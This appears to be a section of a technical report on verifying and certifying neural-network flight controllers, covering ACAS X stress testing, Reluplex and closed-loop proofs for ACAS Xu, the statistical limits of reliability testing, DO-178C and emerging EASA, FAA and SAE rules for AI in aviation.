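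*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports searches for failures in prototypes of ACAS X. The searches found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. These are not failure rates, because the searches were designed to make the system fail. But random simulation with the same computing time found no failures in encounters between two aircraft.

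Most of the failures had several causes. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft advised to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In others, a pilot at first manoeuvred against the advice, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another as they passed. According to the paper, such cases are extremely rare in practice. The designers could have prevented some of them by making the system alert earlier, but it would then have given more unnecessary alerts.

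The most important finding involved three aircraft. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, each sending the other a message not to climb or not to descend. In some encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and ended up with identical instructions, so they kept closing without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it. It came from the system's own design rather than from a pilot's reckless manoeuvre, and tests limited to pairs of aircraft would never have revealed it.

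The same paper also reports a search for cases in which one system failed and the other did not. In 27,000 simulated sequences, the search found 28 near mid-air collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. The reverse search found 39. ACAS X was better overall, but it introduced some new failures, partly because it alerts later. Developers of a learned controller could use this kind of search after retraining to find situations that the old version handled safely and the new one does not.

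### Replacing the table with 45 neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists the seven inputs used to choose the advice: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they are too close vertically, and the previous advice. The output is one of five instructions: turn weakly left, strongly left, weakly right or strongly right, or do nothing.

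A table with seven inputs is very large, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate an early version of it. The networks are about 1,000 times smaller than the table, according to Bak and Tran's *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous instructions and nine values of the time until the aircraft are too close vertically. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 units in six layers. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) says the FAA was exploring this design.

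*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that one network has about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 together have roughly 600,000. It also reproduces a plot comparing the table's advice with a network's, in which the network has unsafe regions that the table does not. The networks are learned controllers, and evidence about the table does not automatically apply to them.

### What Reluplex proved about single decisions

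*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that can prove statements about such networks for every input in a given range. Each unit adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which of the 300 units output zero, the network would reduce to linear equations. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Reluplex searches for an input that would break a stated property. It splits the problem into cases based on the state of each unit only when it has to. If the search finishes without finding such an input, the property holds for every input in the range. The tool handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

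One property is that the network commands a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved properties of this kind for the ACAS Xu networks, and *Compositional Verification* later used it to prove that the advice stays safe throughout 177 regions of the input space. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes the 45 networks and a set of ten such properties as a widely recognised test case for verification tools.

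### Why correct decisions can add up to a collision

These properties each concern a single decision, but an encounter is a long sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A left turn may be sensible now and a right turn ten seconds later, yet together they can put the aircraft back on its original course. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof must therefore include the aircraft's motion, and gives examples of such "closed-loop" proofs for simplified systems.

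Bak and Tran attempted a closed-loop proof for the 45 networks over their full range of speeds and directions. To make the problem as easy as they could, they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every instruction immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. A system that could not avoid collisions under these conditions would be unlikely to avoid them in real traffic.

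They worked backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into small groups, 1.27 million in the first attempt.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those positions, and keep the ones where the networks would have given the instruction that led to the collision.
4. Repeat until no positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than ten nautical miles apart, where the encounter begins.

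If no positions remain for any group, the system is safe. If the steps lead back to the start of an encounter, a collision may be possible from there. The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so Bak and Tran replayed each suspected collision with the original networks.

They usually found a real failure within a minute. In the most worrying one, the uncrewed aircraft was already moving clear of the path of an aircraft behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. The aircraft would not have collided if the system had done nothing, and a risk ratio can hide this kind of failure. Another collision probably came from how the networks receive directions. When the other aircraft passes directly behind, its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn at that moment.

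Random simulation made the networks look safer. When one aircraft was climbing or descending relative to the other, a batch of 1.5 million simulations found 0.07 collisions on average, so about 93% of batches would have contained none. A batch with no collisions gives an upper bound of two in a million on the probability of a collision. That bound is correct, but it doesn't show that the networks had no faults. Across 150 million of these simulations, every collision involved an uncrewed aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less, whereas Bak and Tran's method found a collision at 964 feet per second.

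The researchers did prove safety for part of the speed range. If the uncrewed aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the rounded version of the system never has a near mid-air collision under the same ideal assumptions. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Few uncrewed aircraft fly that fast, so the result is more useful as a demonstration that the method works than as a basis for approving these networks.

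The networks were an early prototype, so these failures do not count against the approved airline system. No collision-avoidance system prevents every collision, and regulators accept a low risk ratio, which is a fair defence of the networks in the unavoidable cases. A certifier would still want to know about an aircraft that turned back into danger, however rarely it happened.

### Verification up to 2026

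Bak and Tran's method does not depend on the size or type of the network, because it runs the network without analysing its equations. This made it much faster than an earlier proof for a simplified system, which took 227 hours of processor time with both aircraft's speeds fixed. Bak and Tran proved safety at the same two speeds in about a minute, with larger networks.

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images. This matters for aircraft that detect others by camera. But a proof about images needs a mathematical description of every image that shows an approaching aircraft, which is much harder to write than a range of distances and speeds.

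The largest closed-loop result in this line of work is still the one for the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have about 600,000 adjustable numbers but only five continuous inputs. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables* instead uses binary decision diagrams, which store a table as a branching series of yes-or-no questions and merge identical branches. Such a diagram can reproduce a table exactly, so the compression need not add errors as the networks did. For a task small enough to have a table, this seems a more promising route to certification than a network that needs a new proof.

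### How far the approach extends to combat

The number of inputs is the main obstacle to using these methods on a fighter. If each input takes ten possible values, five inputs give 100,000 combinations and seven give ten million. The interceptor drone's network has 114 inputs, which would give 10¹¹⁴. Some of those inputs are related, so there are fewer distinct situations than that, but still far too many for a table. The designers of ACAS X kept their problem manageable by reducing all the horizontal motion to a single number, the time until the aircraft are too close, but nobody has found a similar summary of an air battle.

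The encounter models would be harder to replace. They describe pilots who are not trying to collide, and millions of hours of radar data show how such pilots fly. An enemy would choose manoeuvres because they cause trouble. Adaptive stress testing found sudden turns and climbs that the developers could reasonably set aside as very unlikely, but these would be good tactics for an enemy who knew about them.

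Collision avoidance also has a definition of failure that a computer can check from the positions of two aircraft. For tactics, designers would have to set penalties for firing too early, losing a wingman or attacking the wrong aircraft, and changing any of these penalties could change the calculated policy.

The approach could still cover part of a combat aircraft's job, such as keeping an uncrewed wingman clear of friendly aircraft. That task involves few inputs, the other pilots cooperate, and training flights could supply data for an encounter model. The designers would need a different definition of a near miss, because fighters in close formation routinely fly less than 500 feet apart.

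## Civil certification rules and failure rates too low to test

ACAS X had to outperform an older system, and simulations can show a 20% reduction in near collisions fairly easily. Software that flies an airliner has to meet an absolute target instead. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm such a rate by counting successful flights, so civil regulators look mainly at how engineers built the software.

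### Where one in a billion comes from

The European guidance for large airliners explains how regulators set the limit for catastrophic failures. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million flight hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. Each may therefore happen about once in a billion flight hours. Less serious failures may happen more often.

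| Worst effect of the failure | Permitted frequency per flight hour | Failure-free testing needed with one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 340,000 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 4 months |

The last column applies the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. For catastrophic failures, the bound requires about three billion hours, or roughly 40 years of flying by all the world's jets.

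Engineers can support such figures for hardware by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent parts. If two independent computers each break down once in 100,000 hours, both will break down in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. This doesn't work for two copies of one program, because they will make the same mistake when they receive the same input.

### The 1993 arguments

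Two papers from 1993 set out why testing cannot fill this gap for software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start with a program that receives K inputs an hour and has the same small probability p of failing on each. The probability of a failure within t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

Flight-control software typically reads its inputs at least ten times a second. To have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it must fail on fewer than three inputs in 10¹⁵. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

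Developers who extrapolate from the faults they have already fixed would still need impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The "fly-fix-fly" cycle on the X-62A has the same limitation, because each fix leaves rarer faults that take longer to find.

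Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on the output. The failure rate calculation then depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what an assessor should believe after a clean record. If the assessor starts with no preference among the possible failure rates, the probability that software with t failure-free hours will run for another s hours without failing is

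t / (t + s).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. Someone who claims a rate of one failure in a billion hours after a feasible test must therefore have been nearly convinced of it before the test. Suppose an assessor thinks a program is equally likely to fail once in a billion hours or once in 100,000. After 10,000 hours without failure, the probability of the lower failure rate rises only from 50% to 52.5%.

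Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good development practice, similar products and formal proof. They concluded that none of it could justify such an extreme claim. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that one can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

### Whether faster simulation escapes the problem

Butler and Finelli considered running the tests faster than real time. If testing one input takes R hours, the expected time to the first failure is

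RKt / P,

where P is the permitted probability of failure in a flight of t hours. A program that receives one input a day, and needs only a tenth of a second to test each, would take 1.3 years. They thought this would not help flight control, which receives inputs constantly and tends to use all of its computer's capacity. Someone also has to check whether each output was right.

Computing has since weakened that part of the argument. A thousand computers, each simulating flight at a thousand times real speed, could complete three billion hours in about four months. EUROCONTROL's tests of ACAS Xa represented ten times as many flight hours because they simulated only encounters between aircraft. A program can also recognise a simulated crash without human help, though judging a tactical decision is harder.

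But simulation adds its own error, which the tester must know to the same precision. Suppose a simulator omits a fault that causes one crash in ten million hours. Three billion simulated hours without a crash would appear to support a rate of one crash in a billion hours, when the true rate is at least 100 times higher. As with the small drones, unless the tester can use physics to rule out such omissions, doing so by comparison with real flights would take as many real hours as testing without a simulator.

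The simulator must also generate rare conditions as often as they really occur. If it generates a dangerous combination of icing and sensor failure 100 times too rarely, it will underestimate the resulting crashes by the same factor. Comparing two systems requires less accuracy from the simulator, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. This helped with ACAS X, which had an approved predecessor, but a new learned controller may not have one.

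### What DO-178C requires instead

Civil authorities generally accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US organisation RTCA, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. A safety assessment of the aircraft first gives each piece of software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence and more independent checking, but the standard does not assign a failure rate to software.

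Engineers start with what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each system, and refine those until they are detailed enough to code. Reviewers check that every requirement leads to code and tests, and that all the code serves some requirement. This lets them find missing functions and functions that nobody asked for.

Testers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests run. The code might contain a rule such as "if the aircraft is below 500 feet and descending fast, pull up".

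- At level C, the tests must execute every statement, including the pull-up.
- At level B, they must also make the whole condition come out both true and false.
- At level A, they must show that height and descent rate can each change the result on their own. Three cases are enough: low and fast, low and slow, and high and fast.

All this shows that the engineers built what the requirements specify. Inferring a failure rate of one in a billion hours from that is a judgement, supported by decades of airline service. The requirements can also be wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software, working largely as specified, responded to a faulty sensor by pushing their noses down.

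### Why a trained network fits badly

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyses the gaps that prevent existing standards from being reliably used for AI. The most basic gap is in the chain of requirements. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that training breaks this chain because nobody can trace thousands of weights to what the aircraft must do. For example, an engineer can require the interceptor drone to pass within three metres of its target, but no single weight in its network implements that requirement.

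Engineers can still use DO-178C to show that the aircraft's computer runs the trained network exactly, with every weight as the developers approved it, but this doesn't show whether the weights are good.

Structural coverage also reveals much less about a network than about hand-written code, for which full coverage is hard to achieve. A network's code repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can execute nearly every line. A stricter tester could require each unit to switch both on and off. A few tests might achieve that for the 300 units in one of the ACAS Xu networks, but they would sample almost none of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off.

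### The new standards and rules

Regulators and industry are working on replacements for the missing links, but none of the four documents below is yet a binding rule for learned flight software.

| Document | What it covers | Reinforcement learning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE–EUROCAE standard ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Fixed models trained on labelled data, up to level C | Left for the second issue | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
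| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | AI that assists people or works with them | Predates EASA's draft guidance on it | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed third issue | The same, plus AI with little or no human intervention | Included | Non-binding draft |
| FAA roadmap | Safety of AI in aircraft | No special category; divides AI by whether it keeps learning in service | Strategy document |

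**The SAE–EUROCAE standard.** SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, describes a draft standard for both aircraft and air traffic systems. Developers cannot use the standard for software that a safety assessment puts above level C, which excludes any controller whose failure could destroy an airliner. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June 2026. A separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

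The standard's first issue covers supervised learning, which uses examples with known correct answers that developers can inspect for errors and omissions before training. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed set of examples, so an equivalent standard would also have to cover the simulator and the rewards. The first issue also leaves out human factors, which include most of what pilots and air traffic controllers could assess.

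The presentation states that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance" at agreed error thresholds. This is reasonable for a network that detects runways, because the hazard is failing to detect one. It would be a poor principle for a learned controller. For example, Heron's agent performed perfectly against Banger but sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) divides AI into levels according to the human's role. At level 1, AI assists a person. At level 2, it can act automatically under human supervision. At level 3, it operates with limited or no real-time human intervention, as a learned controller would on an aircraft with no safety pilot.

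EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act, which applies to aviation through the sector's own regulations. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as technical guidance on making AI trustworthy, in line with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA published the proposal before extending its draft guidance to reinforcement learning. A second proposal will apply the general framework to aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. EASA planned it for 2026 but had not published it as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

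The agency's guidance has moved faster than its rules. The latest finished issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

As evidence, EASA wants developers to declare an operational domain, the conditions in which the AI should work, and to validate the AI there in normal, abnormal and extreme cases. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, explains that this domain replaces the broken chain of requirements. The certifier asks whether the AI was operating inside its declared limits instead of which rule produced an action. Testers then know which conditions to cover, though a network can still fail within them. The draft also lets AI gather experience in "shadow operations",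 which would help show where a simulator is wrong.

EASA treats human assessors mainly as users who need training, suitable alerts and a way to override the system. It warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Knowing that a pilot likes how an agent flies would let authorities answer few of the questions EASA wants them to ask.

The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A controller trained in a simulator and then frozen is learned AI. The FAA expects its general safety regulations to be adequate for such systems because they specify results rather than methods. It considers its detailed software guidance inadequate, and suggests extensive stress tests of the AI, followed by tests of the system and the aircraft. Every retrained version needs its own safety assurance. AI that learns in service remains a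 research topic.

For now, the FAA writes an "issue paper" for each project that sets out how the applicant can show compliance. This lets the FAA and applicants learn from real products, but it gives the next applicant little certainty. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

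The roadmap says designers should treat AI as a computer, not a human, because AI malfunctions differently from people. It also deliberately avoids the word "trust". This is nearly the opposite of DARPA's approach to the X-62A, and it is a useful warning against interpreting an agent's grade in Project Bluebird's exam like a trainee's.

### How authorities approve training simulators

Authorities already approve full flight simulators partly on pilots' opinions. Before an airline can train crews in one, the operator must compare the simulator with flight-test data in a long list of manoeuvres. For a normal take-off, US rules allow errors of 3 knots in airspeed and 20 feet in height. Pilots then carry out subjective tests as a formal part of the approval, flying the simulator and judging whether it handles, looks and sounds like the aircraft.

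Pilots' judgement matters most where data are scarce. In 2016 the FAA added standards for simulating full stalls, in which the wing has lost much of its lift. Few manufacturers have thorough flight data on full stalls, so the standards rely partly on a pilot with suitable stall experience to assess the stall model.

This is a sensible use of expert opinion because the simulator is meant to teach a person. A small error in how the aircraft shakes does little harm if the trainee learns the right recovery. An instructor also supervises the trainee's first airline flights and can correct bad habits.

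Approval for training is weak evidence that a simulator can support a claim about failure rates. To support such a claim, the simulator has to predict what will happen in flights that nobody has made, and its errors carry over into the estimated rate. A 20-foot error in height hardly matters to a trainee at take-off, but it is a fifth of the 100-foot vertical distance that defines a near mid-air collision. A learned controller may also exploit errors that no assessor would notice from the cockpit.

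### A proposal for reinforcement learning

Ribeiro and colleagues have published a full proposal for certifying reinforcement learning in air transport. They define four levels according to how much harm the application could do and how much authority it has. An applicant must meet the requirements for the application's level and every level below it.

| Evidence about | Level D (minor harm) | Level A (catastrophic harm) |
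|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A declaration that it fairly represents real operations | Training in safe real operations or a high-fidelity simulator, with all ranges of uncertainty tested and validated |
| Aircraft | A declaration that the simulated one is a fair representation | Training with real data from the aircraft, and safeguards for when it responds unexpectedly |
| Actions | A map from common situations to actions, with no forbidden actions | Analysis of whole sequences, with no temporary "bad" states, and contingency plans |
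| Hazards | Tests of a fair number of cases | Tests of the whole operating range and the worst cases, and safeguards that predict hazards and untested situations |
| Changes | A declaration that existing functions will not suffer | A new certification after any change |

The applicant would also hand over the network's weights, the training software and an analysis of the controller's response time. None of the requirements tables lists an expert's approval.

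The proposal by Ribeiro and colleagues calls for evidence about the right things, especially the simulator, but leaves the hardest quantities undefined. It gives no numerical definition of a "high level of fidelity" and does not specify a failure rate. It would limit neural networks at the top two levels to combinations of situations and actions that have already been tested. Exactly the same speed, height and position almost never recur, so a certifier would have to decide how similar a new situation must be to a tested one. Even very similar situations can produce different outputs, as when the ACAS Xu networks' advice changed abruptly for an aircraft passing directly behind.

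The ban on temporary bad states suits an airliner, but it would rule out much of air combat, where a pilot may accept brief danger to gain a better position. Ribeiro and colleagues call the framework a starting point and plan to try it on applications that are nearly finished. They also describe a circular problem, in which researchers cannot fully study the differences between simulation and operations until the law allows deployment.

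Designers can make certification easier by giving the network less to do. Gaudet compared three flight controllers in a simulated hypersonic interceptor: a conventional autopilot, one whose settings a network adjusted during flight, and a fully learned controller. All three did about equally well in ideal conditions. When the aerodynamics were uncertain or the target manoeuvred, the adjusted autopilot beat the conventional one, and the fully learned controller beat both. The adjusted autopilot gives up some performance compared with the fully learned controller but keeps a structure that engineers know how to analyse. They could limit the settings to a safe range, but would still have to check that rapid changes within that range cannot make the aircraft unstable.

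### Whether the standard is too strict for uncrewed and military aircraft

The one-in-a-billion target comes from accidents to aircraft full of passengers, but an uncrewed aircraft that crashes in an empty desert kills nobody. The FAA accepts this reasoning and suggests that level D may be appropriate for a small uncrewed aircraft even if a software failure could cause loss of control. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the European proposal likewise encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

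Flying where few people live can make a low casualty rate much easier to demonstrate. Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 hours over land so empty that only one crash in 1,000 would hit anyone. It would hit a person about once in ten million hours. Its operator could support the crash rate with 30,000 failure-free hours, such as 300 hours from each of 100 identical drones, and use population maps to estimate the chance that a crash hits someone.

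Military commanders can also argue that delay does harm, because a controller that crashes occasionally may still save lives if it replaces pilots on dangerous missions. Civil certification has traditionally given no credit for such benefits, but EASA's draft concept paper would. According to mefby, AI that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would be catastrophic.

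Nobody has shown by testing that hand-written flight software meets the target either, so it would be a double standard to demand three billion test hours from developers of learned controllers. But hand-written software has a development process that inspectors can follow and that has a long service record, and learned controllers need some substitute for both.

The argument that no one is aboard also applies only while the aircraft stays away from people. An uncrewed wingman flying beside an F-35 can kill the F-35's pilot, and an armed one can kill people far away. People on the ground or in a passing airliner have not agreed to take a military risk. An authority could reasonably approve a controller for use over a desert range but refuse it for formation flying.

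The published evidence falls far short of even a much weaker target. If a military authority accepted one catastrophic failure in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the airliner rate, it would need about 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. A hundred aircraft flying 300 hours a year would take ten years to accumulate them, and the controller could not be retrained during that time. In December 2022, AI agents controlled the X-62A for about 17 hours. Even if a single unchanging agent had flown all those hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about one failure every six hours.
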